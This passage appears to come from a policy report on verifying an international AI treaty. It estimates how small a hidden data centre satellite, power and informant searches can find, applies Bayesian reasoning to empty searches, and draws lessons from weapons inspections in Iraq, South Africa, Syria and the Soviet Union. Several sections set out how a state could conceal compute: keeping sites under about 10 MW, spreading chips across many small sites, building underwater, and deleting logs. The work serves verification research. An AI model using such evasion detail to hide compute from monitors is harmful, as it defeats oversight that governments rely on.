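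Smuggled chips are hidden from Washington but not necessarily from Beijing, since Chinese law does not forbid their sale. If China declared them at the start of a treaty with the United States, much of the uncertainty in the smuggling estimates would disappear. If it did not, the United States would be left with a range 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, equal to 130 clusters of 10,000. However, most of the sales that journalists have documented involved a few thousand chips or fewer, so a large total does not imply a large secret site. The estimates also exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres, as would a treaty that covered only Chinese territory.

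### How small a site can a search find?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of AI hardware into watching known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as facilities shrink. Large sites are easier to detect from outside because a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and only large ones need unusual equipment to remove it. The table shows how the detectable signs weaken as sites get smaller.

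| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling | Places that resemble it | Prospects for finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Very large cooling plant | The largest data centres and industrial plants | Good, and hiding it would be difficult |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, on a building of about 2,000 m² | 335–1,325 data centres worldwide, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines | Fairly good if nobody is hiding it |
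| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses | Very poor, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

The case for the 10,000 row is that a line of cooling towers stands out beside a building of only 2,000 m². In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A facility with a tenth of the capacity has no cooling towers, and its remaining equipment looks like a hospital's.

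The experimental evidence for this threshold is thin and comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. These results leave unclear where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection begins. The perfect score above 10 MW also comes from a small sample, and a program that found 20 sites out of 20 might still have a true success rate of only 86%. The test used known data centres, whose owners were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold relies on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

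A search also needs a low rate of false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand across a country with a million large buildings, analysts would have to rule out a thousand sites. They might manage that with high-resolution images and other records, but not with a challenge inspection at every site.

Electricity records can narrow the list of possible sites, because a computing cluster draws a high, steady load while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and smelters also draw high, steady loads. The US government has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, some as large as 500 MW, and their electricity use looks much like that of AI sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting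 AI training from power consumption. Utilities in the inspected state would also have to hand over their records, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them.

Other methods add less. Chips exchange most of their data inside the cluster during training, so intercepted internet traffic reveals little. Vibration or noise sensors can confirm a suspected site, even an underground one, but someone has to place them nearby first. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments also watch for large payments to chip suppliers and for imports that exceed what a region's declared data centres need. Payment and import records can lead to small sites that satellites would miss, but only if the purchases appear in them.

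Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them, but cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that a state is hiding. Hidden sites are the relevant case for a treaty, because a state with an illegal site has every reason to hide it.

### Looking under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examines in detail whether a state could secretly train a frontier model underwater, using 100,000 H100-equivalents, and who would notice. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company now runs small commercial underwater data centers off Hainan.

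Powering and cooling a sealed capsule turned out to be feasible, but repairing the hardware inside looked difficult. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, which they could not do inside the capsule. A government could install many spare parts and connections instead, but this would be very expensive and cause long delays.

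Once an underwater data center was running, outsiders would struggle to detect it. In most open coastal water, its waste heat would change the surface temperature by less than the natural variation. Its transformers would hum at a steady pitch, but so do ships' generators and wind farms, and a listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km to pick up the sound. That usually means inside the rival's territorial waters, where the verifying state would need permission. The site would be easiest to discover during construction, because only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay power cables of the required size, most of those ships can be tracked, and few shipyards can build the capsules.

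Teague and colleagues think a state is more likely to cheat with hidden sites on land than under water. Their study is still relevant to land searches because it separates the chance of detecting a site during construction from the chance of detecting it in operation. If a state finished its hidden site before the treaty began, searchers would have missed the construction phase, their best opportunity to find it. They could make up for part of that loss by checking old satellite images and shipping records.

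### People who might talk

Satellites and meters can detect equipment, but staff may know what it is for and could report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google for Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain data centres. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^287, or 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%.

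The 1% figure is invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. A government would pick loyal people for a secret project and watch them closely, so if one person stayed silent, the others would be more likely to stay silent too. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI systems may take over much of the engineering, so fewer people would know about the project. Some still would, including managers and the technicians who keep the building running.

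An agreement can make it easier for employees to come forward. Baker and colleagues propose showing employees part of what their employer has declared, so that they can report false statements. Inspectors would also meet staff regularly in person, because a state could block telephone lines and websites. Everyone would answer the same narrow questions, which protects trade secrets and keeps a meeting with an inspector from marking anyone as an informer. Staff who do not want to reveal anything may still contradict each other. No lie detector is good enough to settle such cases, and Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing one, because governments could abuse it.

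Paying informants may also help. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people received $83 million after their evidence led to a $415 million settlement with the bank Merrill Lynch. They had the protection of American courts, but an engineer who reports a secret government project in an authoritarian state risks prison or worse, so such a programme might also need to offer refuge abroad.

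National intelligence agencies can recruit sources too, and the IAEA, which does not spy, has often learned of violations from these agencies. Human sources are particularly useful for AI because they can reveal a site of any size. Someone who works at a cluster of 1,000 chips can report it even if the building looks like a hotel from above.

### What an undetected site could do

Suppose a rival has a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest a search can be expected to find, and its chips run at 40% of full speed. The site then performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^18, operations a second. The table shows how long sites of various sizes would take to reach different amounts of training computation.

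| Site (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

Whether a search is good enough therefore depends on the limit it is meant to enforce. The proposed bans described earlier set limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would take eight years to reach the highest limit, giving inspectors time for many more searches, but only about three days to reach the lowest. Further training of an existing model is faster still, since the site would reach 10^23 FLOP in seven hours. Annual searches cannot catch such short runs while they are under way. Inspectors would have to find the site before the run started or find evidence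 afterwards that the site had been used.

The 40% is an assumption, and a secret site with few technicians and many faults might achieve less. But chips can usually perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that managed to train entirely with 8-bit numbers could halve the times in the table.

Better training methods matter more in the long run. If they keep cutting the computation needed by a factor of three each year, then in three years the 10,000-chip site would need only about three and a half months to match a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today. The eight years in the table therefore overstate how long a verifying state could go without worrying about such a site.

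The comparison with leading companies is more reassuring, because OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 170 times as many as this site has. A state with only the hidden site could not keep up with a company of that size, although it could copy published methods. But if it obtained a finished model with a trillion weights, it could run more than 600 copies at once, since 16 H100s can hold a compressed version.

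The chip count and the search support each other. If the suspected million unaccounted-for H100-equivalents were all in one place, they would reach 10^27 FLOP in 29 days, but they would draw about a gigawatt, and a site that large would be very hard to hide. The state could instead spread them over a hundred sites of 10,000 each. A search might miss many of these, though it would have a hundred chances to find one. The sites would also have to work together over slow connections, which developers are learning to do. Baker and colleagues therefore treat inspections of suspect sites as only a supplement and rely more on tracking chips and on informants, both of which can work when the clusters are small.

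### What an empty search is worth

If a search finds nothing, either there is no hidden site or the searchers missed it. For example, if a state has a hidden site in 20 of 100 hypothetical cases, a search that finds 80% of such sites will find 16 and miss 4. It will also find nothing in the 80 cases without a site, so a hidden site exists in 4 of the 84 cases where the search finds nothing, or just under 5%. If the search finds only 30% of hidden sites, it misses 14, and a hidden site exists in 14 of the 94 cases where it finds nothing, or about 15%.

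This is Bayes' rule. If *p* is the probability of a hidden site before the search, and *d* is the probability that the search would find it, the probability that a site exists after an empty search is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Probability of a site before the search | After an empty search that finds 30% of sites | After one that finds 80% | After one that finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
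| 5% | 4% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% | 5% |

The formula assumes that the searchers eventually clear every innocent building they flag. If they leave some suspicious sites unresolved, they can't say the search found nothing, and the result should reassure them less.

Both inputs are guesses. Nobody has a record of how often states that sign AI agreements build secret data centres, so *p* is a judgement based on the rival's motives, its past conduct and the number of chips missing from the count. Two honest analysts could start at 5% and 50%, and after the same good search found nothing, the second would still put the probability above 5%. There is slightly more evidence for *d*, but satellite tests on openly operated data centres do not measure the chance of finding a concealed one. Such numbers can be very uncertain. When Epoch AI estimated smuggling, for example,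 it allowed for anything from 10% to 80% of it coming to light.

A single value for *d* also hides the effect of size. Suppose the 20% consists of a 10% chance of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which the search would find nine times out of ten, and a 10% chance of one with 1,000, which it would find one time out of ten. After an empty search, the probability of the large site falls to about 1%, while that of the small one stays at 10%. The verifying state should then report that a large site is very unlikely and that it has learned almost nothing about small ones, rather than give only the overall probability of 11%.

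Repeated searches help only if they can fail for different reasons. Two independent searches that each find 30% of sites would together find 51%, and if both found nothing, a 20% suspicion that a hidden site exists would fall to 11%. But a second set of satellite images would probably miss the same inconspicuous building as the first. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, which is reasonable for two ordinary buildings of the same size, but a very small site escapes both for the same reason, its size. An interview programme or an audit of chip purchases adds more, because neither depends on how the building looks.

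The rule also guards against treating an empty search as evidence of guilt. If a search has some chance of finding a site that exists, finding nothing must lower suspicion at least slightly. Before the 2003 war, some analysts concluded from empty searches that Iraq must be hiding things well. That reasoning makes it impossible for a rival to prove its innocence. But if the inspected state closes roads or withholds records, the search is less likely to find anything, and the obstruction may itself be a reason to raise *p*.

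Governments could replace some of the guesswork about *d* with experiments. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team tries to evade a verification system and another tries to stop it. A state could have one group hide several test sites on its own territory or an ally's, then see how many its analysts find without being told where to look. If they found 8 out of 10, the best estimate of *d* would be 80%, but with so few sites the 95% confidence interval would run from 44% to 97%. If the state initially thought there was a 20% chance that a rival had a hidden site, a search that found nothing would lower that to between 1% and 12%, depending on where in that interval *d* lies.

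## What nuclear and chemical inspectors learned about proving absence

A verifying state can learn how well searches work by staging exercises and by studying real searches whose outcome later became clear. In Iraq, inspectors missed a large nuclear programme before 1991, and in 2003 they could not convince Washington that the country no longer had forbidden weapons. In South Africa, they confirmed in under three years that the government had given up its nuclear bombs. In Syria, they reported for more than a decade that they could not accept the government's chemical declaration as complete, and it turned out to be incomplete.

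### Iraq's hidden programmes and missing stockpiles

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They counted only the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared, and correctly found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites the inspectors never saw.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Both had the right to inspect any site in the country. That June, Iraqi soldiers kept inspectors out of a military base while trucks carried away the evidence, but the inspectors photographed the cargo. It included parts of calutrons, machines that use large magnets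 to enrich uranium for a bomb. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then dropped the method as inefficient, so few Western analysts had thought to look for it. Iraq admitted to the programme within weeks.

Iraq hid its biological weapons for another four years. UNSCOM visited the main factory, Al Hakam, in 1991, but Iraq presented it as an animal feed plant, and its equipment could have made feed too. Purchase records eventually exposed the deception. In 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, and inspectors could account for only 22 tonnes. Iraq said it had bought the medium for hospital tests, but its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. They also needed small packs, and this medium had come in large drums.

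In July 1995 Iraq admitted to producing anthrax and botulinum toxin but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then acknowledged that it had filled bombs and missile warheads, and led inspectors to a chicken farm that held more than half a million pages of documents. Kamel also told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its forbidden weapons. That was largely true, but Iraq had destroyed many of them secretly in 1991, without inspectors present or full records, so it could no longer prove that it had complied.

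UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002. UNSCOM's successor carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found a few empty chemical warheads and some missiles that somewhat exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles. Iraq destroyed about 70 of the missiles under supervision. The IAEA reported in March 2003 that it had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme.

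The inspectors also listed what Iraq could not explain. An air force document suggested that Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared, so some might still exist. The US government argued that Iraq had to account for such gaps and that inspectors did not have to find the weapons. The US invaded after less than four months of inspections. The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team, then searched the occupied country and questioned captured officials. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It also found that Saddam had wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons. A state without banned weapons may therefore still obstruct inspectors to keep another enemy unsure.

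### How South Africa's production records survived

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material that October. The agency's member states asked it to check that the inventory was complete as well as correct. South Africa had by then dismantled six nuclear bombs and an unfinished seventh, but President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal this until March 1993.

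The main danger was that South Africa had made more bomb-grade uranium than it declared. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb. An enrichment plant splits it into a small product with a high share of uranium-235 and a large amount of waste with a low share. It neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the quantities must balance:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

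Small errors in this balance can hide enough uranium for a bomb. Suppose a plant processes 100 tonnes of natural uranium into a product that is 90% uranium-235. Waste containing 0.30% uranium-235 would imply about 458 kg of product, but if the waste really contains 0.25%, the plant has made about 514 kg. The extra 56 kg contains 50 kg of uranium-235, twice the amount that the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb.

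The inspectors found apparent discrepancies in South Africa's balance in 1992. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), they then examined many thousands of operating records, including those for periods when the pilot plant was shut down, and technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to its design. The discrepancy shrank to within the normal uncertainty of such records. The inspectors' separate estimate of how much the plant could have produced also matched the declaration. They gave lower priority to a discrepancy at a larger plant designed for low-enriched uranium, which was still unresolved in 1993.

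These records survived by luck. In a training interview from PNNL, an American national laboratory, veterans of the inspection recall that the plant had broken its own rules by keeping 15 years of records. South Africa would not let the inspectors remove the archive, but it allowed them to take some samples. The FBI and agencies in other countries independently dated the ink and paper, and their results matched the dates on the documents.

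Other evidence had been destroyed or never recorded. South Africa finished destroying most of the classified weapons documents on 23 March 1993, the day before de Klerk's announcement, so the inspectors had to compare the serial numbers of surviving parts with the bombs' construction logbooks. They matched. Nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium sent to the weapons programme, because the engineers had considered it ordinary metal. The inspectors recommended destroying the remaining sensitive parts and drawings, and after three months the archive, because these could have helped someone else build a bomb, but this made a later recheck harder.

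South Africa opened every site that the inspectors asked to see, including an old coal mine where it had once stored a bomb. It also filled its two nuclear test shafts with sand and concrete while they watched, and gave them a standing invitation to return. According to South African History Online, the final confirmation that South Africa had dismantled the weapons came in August 1994. Even so, the IAEA worded its findings cautiously, saying that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amounts were right and that it had found no indication of remaining weapon parts.

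### From auditing declarations to looking for what they omit

Iraq had shown that a perfect audit of declared material could miss a weapons programme. The IAEA already had a duty to check that declarations were complete, but few practical means of doing so. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement.

Under the protocol, a state also reports activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts, and describes every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory can then find microscopic uranium particles on the cloths and measure how enriched they are. Analysts at headquarters compare the state's reports with satellite images, trade data, scientific papers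 and tips from governments, and ask about any inconsistencies. The protocol gives inspectors many more ways to catch an omission, though they still cannot go wherever they like.

Where the IAEA has completed this work, it may draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For states without the protocol, it says this only of declared material. To draw the broader conclusion, the agency must have found no indication that declared material was diverted and no indication of undeclared material or activities. The IAEA reviews the conclusion every year and has recently drawn it for more than 70 states. Because the conclusion depends on a thorough search finding no such indications, it is only as reliable as that search.

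The protocol can also prompt a government to examine its own laboratories more closely. South Korea's protocol came into force in February 2004, and that August the country told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium in 2000.

An AI inspectorate could use the same two-part wording. It could report no sign of forbidden training at known data centres based on their records. It would need a search like those described earlier before it could report no sign of undeclared data centres.

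### What Syria had not declared

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, began checking Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons programme. About 1,300 tonnes of weapons and ingredients were permanently eliminated, according to The Star's *Chemical weapons inspectors granted access to Assad-era sites in Syria, say sources* (2025), and inspectors confirmed that all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed.

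The inspectors also kept finding gaps. By October 2024 they had recorded 26 unresolved issues, and Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights. With each amendment, the government admitted something it had left out. Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017, at Khan Shaykhun. But as long as President Bashar al-Assad remained in power, the inspectors could report only that the declaration was not accurate and complete, and could not show where the missing weapons were.

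Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists more than 100 places that may have been involved in the programme, besides the 26 that Assad's government declared. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these places. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* reports that a British diplomat told the Security Council this disproved Assad's repeated claims that he had no active programme after 2014.

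The new government declared the finds in June, along with another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents. The munitions were empty, according to *The situation in the Middle East* (United Nations, 2026), a transcript of the Security Council's September debate. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that inspectors watched the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The finds prove that the earlier declaration was false, but they do not yet prove that Syria had kept large stocks of chemical agents. When the OPCW reported in May, 19 of the 26 issues were still open, and some of them concerned large quantities of these agents.

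Even a cooperative government cannot always supply the missing evidence. Syria's new government reported 75 undeclared gas cylinders near Aleppo, but they had disappeared by the time inspectors arrived in January 2026, and possible pieces of them turned up in a scrapyard. Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW team leader, told the Security Council that the new government had no institutional knowledge of the old programme, according to the United Nations' *Over 100 Additional Sites May Be Linked to Syria's Chemical-Weapons Programme*. Bombing has also buried evidence under rubble. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW doubts the country can ever submit a 100% accurate declaration.

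In 2007, Israel bombed a building in Syria's eastern desert and said that it had been a secret reactor. The IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its obligations in 2011, as Reuters' *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026) recounts, but Assad's government never explained the site. But in 2024, 17 years after the bombing, samples that the agency took from one of three related locations still contained processed uranium particles, according to Arms Control Today (2025).

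In August 2026 Syria's new government told the IAEA about a hidden store of nuclear material. The following month the agency confirmed that the building had been a reactor under construction and that the store held about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, 55 of them already in fuel rods (Murphy 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). That much uranium would fit into less than four cubic metres.

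Inspectors in Iraq and Syria had long lists of gaps that the governments could not explain. In Syria the gaps concealed real weapons, while in Iraq by 2003 they mostly reflected lost or destroyed paperwork. An unexplained gap therefore justifies further inspection, but inspectors can't reliably infer from it what is there.

### Which of these traces AI would leave

South Africa differed from the other cases mainly in its willing cooperation. A cooperative state can volunteer information that inspectors would not have known to ask for. But a state can also cooperate on one part of its programme to protect another, as Assad's government did when it gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and kept other weapons. So even when a state cooperates, inspectors need evidence that is hard to fake. A government that wanted to prove its restraint in AI could open its data centres and let its engineers talk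 to inspectors, but it still could not prove that it had kept no copy of a model.

Of the inspectors' methods, checking purchase records has the closest counterpart in AI. Records of chip sales could expose a hidden data centre, much as records of growth medium sales exposed Iraq's biological programme. But missing chips are weaker evidence of a forbidden AI system. Bacteria use up growth medium, so the missing 17 tonnes suggested that Iraq had grown something, whereas missing chips may be idle or resold.

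Inspectors could also draw up a balance for computation like the one for uranium, by comparing what a site's chips could have done with the work in its logs. The balance would need to be very accurate. In a year, 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of full speed perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If 1% of that were missing from the logs, the gap could hide a training run above 10^24 FLOP, the strictest of the proposed limits. Inspectors also can't date an electronic log by its ink, but the operator could give them a digital fingerprint of each day's log as it was written. The fingerprint would reveal any later change to the log, but not whether the log was false when written.

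Computation leaves no trace like the uranium particles that inspectors collect on swabs. Once an operator erases a chip's memory, swabbing the chip will not show whether it trained a language model or forecast the weather. The equipment left in an abandoned data centre would show only that someone had run computers there.

The value of quick access depends on what inspectors are looking for. Iraq needed trucks to remove its calutrons, and a state would need many more to clear out a large cluster. A day's notice is often acceptable in nuclear inspections because cleaners rarely remove every particle of nuclear material. But an operator could delete logs or carry off a model's weights in minutes, so inspectors would need copies of the logs before any dispute began.

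Time helped the inspectors in every case, because documents surfaced and people changed sides. It would help less with AI, because training methods improve. South Africa's case took almost three years, and after that long, a much smaller site might be able to reproduce the model in question.

Gaps in monitoring also do lasting damage to verification. Inspectors have not returned to the Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Murphy reports that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the attacks, enough for ten bombs if enriched further, and that the IAEA no longer knows how much of it remains. After a similar interruption, AI inspectors could recount the chips, but they could find out what the chips had computed in the meantime only if logging had continued and they had reason to trust the logs.

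### Three inspections or seven

Governments must decide how much doubt to accept, however good the evidence is. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to banning all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always tell a small one from an earthquake, so both sides accepted that inspectors should visit some of the suspicious sites. According to the March 1963 article *Towards a Test Ban*, the United States had cut its demand to ten inspections a year and then to seven, while the Soviet Union refused to allow more than three. Washington said that without inspections the Soviet Union could conceal tests below five kilotons.

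Simple arithmetic shows why neither number was obviously right. Suppose that seismometers recorded 50 ambiguous events a year, that inspectors picked sites among them at random, and that they recognised a test whenever they visited one. The chance of catching at least one test would then be:

| Secret tests in a year | With three inspections | With seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
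| 3 | 17% | 37% |
| 10 | 50% | 81% |

Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events. A government that feared a single secret test would still have found both numbers inadequate, while one that feared only a long series of tests might have accepted either, particularly if it thought a modest risk of exposure would deter the other side. To choose between them, each government had to decide how much a secret test would harm it and how much spying it would tolerate. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The negotiations failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left underground tests legal.

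*The Politics of Verification*, by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, examines the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. According to Daley's summary, monitoring technology alone never settles what counts as adequate verification. Technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, since every instrument has a detection limit and every method of cheating has drawbacks. Within that range, political actors decide how much risk to accept, and some of them use real uncertainties to get the result they want.

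One such uncertainty concerned tests in large underground cavities. In 1959 scientists described how a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in one, and Corden says this became a concern in the negotiations. The method could work, but how well depended on the rock, the difficulty of digging the cavity, and whether outsiders would notice the digging. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions that most favoured a cheat, while supporters stressed the practical problems and the consequences of being caught. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article that shares its title with Gallagher's book, argues that opponents in later test-ban debates presented ordinary uncertainties in seismic monitoring as a fatal flaw. It concludes that the main obstacle was the unwillingness of several US administrations to restrict testing further.

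According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), however, President John F. Kennedy rejected his advisers' unanimous recommendation in July 1962 to insist on inspections for a ban on nuclear weapons in space. He asked whether America's own sensors would be enough. He was willing to accept a less certain check because the alternative was no agreement. The lower stakes probably also mattered, since a few bombs in orbit would have added little to the missiles each side already had on the ground, whereas secret underground tests could have improved Soviet weapons.

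The same judgment will shape any agreement on AI. Daley thinks limited monitoring is most plausible when neither government expects a short lead in AI to become permanent. In that case, a late or incomplete warning is still useful. A government that believes one secret model could give its rival lasting dominance will want near-certainty, which no search of a large country can provide.

Demanding certainty can also make it harder to achieve. In Daley's account, a state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves the other side with more doubt. Critics on that side then use the doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying.

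Joint experiments might narrow the dispute before positions become fixed. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later built its ideas into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, likewise calls for research on AI verification that both countries can trust. Daley proposes that both sides start such work before any treaty and run it in short cycles, testing what a monitoring system detects, how fast it gives warning and what secrets it leaks.

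## Why the ban on biological weapons has never been verified

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no inspectors and no agreed way to establish whether a member is complying. It had 184 members by its 2022 review conference, according to CBW Events, a reporting service run by the analyst Richard Guthrie. The test-ban negotiators of 1963 could not choose between three inspections a year and seven, but the governments that banned biological weapons nine years later agreed to none. This is an awkward precedent for AI because biology, like AI, is mostly civilian, easy to do on a small scale and quick to change. How much the precedent matters depends on whether verification failed because of biology itself or because of the governments involved.

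### A ban defined by purpose

The convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the ban rests on a "general purpose criterion", which prohibits everything relevant unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

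This gave the drafters a rule that does not go out of date, since it covers germs that nobody has discovered yet. But it is hard to say what would prove a breach. One banned missile was enough to prove a breach of the INF Treaty, whereas a flask of anthrax bacteria may belong to a vaccine laboratory, and the convention sets no amount above which the flask becomes illegal.

In 1972 the lack of inspections seemed tolerable. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. Britain's 1969 draft would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the final convention left this out. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the convention's three official custodians, the United States, Russia and Britain, each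 have a veto. Russia made the only such complaint so far in 2022, when it accused the United States of supporting weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposed investigation.

### Fifteen years of secrecy

The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines, some of which it did make. Scientists there and in separate army laboratories worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, and bred bacteria that resisted antibiotics. By some estimates, the programme employed up to about 60,000 people at its height. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, had 20,000-litre fermenters.

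The first strong clue came from an accident in April 1979, when at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from an army laboratory, but some American scientists found the official account plausible when Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues could investigate in the city only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 they showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. They estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores.

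Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, confirmed the wider programme after he defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. Satellites had photographed several of the sites, but the images could not show what the scientists inside were growing.

Despite its many employees, the programme had existed for about fifteen years before a senior insider exposed it. The state controlled employees' travel, told many of them that they were working on defence, and divided the work so that few knew about the whole programme. A verifying state that relies on whistleblowers to expose a secret AI project should expect a determined government to take the same precautions.

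### The visits of 1991 to 1994

Britain and the United States privately raised Pasechnik's account with Moscow. Soviet officials denied having an offensive programme but let a joint team visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the visitors found a test chamber with marks on its steel that looked like damage from small explosions, which would suggest that scientists had been testing bomblets. Their hosts said that a workman had used a hammer on a badly fitting door. At a virus institute in Siberia, a technician told a British visitor that the staff were working with smallpox. Only two laboratories, in Moscow and Atlanta, had international approval to keep the virus. The institute's managers said the technician had been misunderstood.

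In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed that each side could visit any non-military biological site at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as commercial secrets were protected. American and British teams visited Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. At Pokrov, which made animal vaccines, they saw bunkers built to withstand a nuclear attack. Russian teams then visited American and British sites, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer.

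These teams had wider access than any later proposal would have given inspectors, but they still could not determine whether Russia had an active programme. Russia had admitted to a past programme, so suspicious equipment might have been left over from it. Distinguishing leftover equipment from equipment still in use would have required a full account of the old programme, and the account Russia gave the UN in 1992 was brief and, in the view of the United States and Britain, incomplete.

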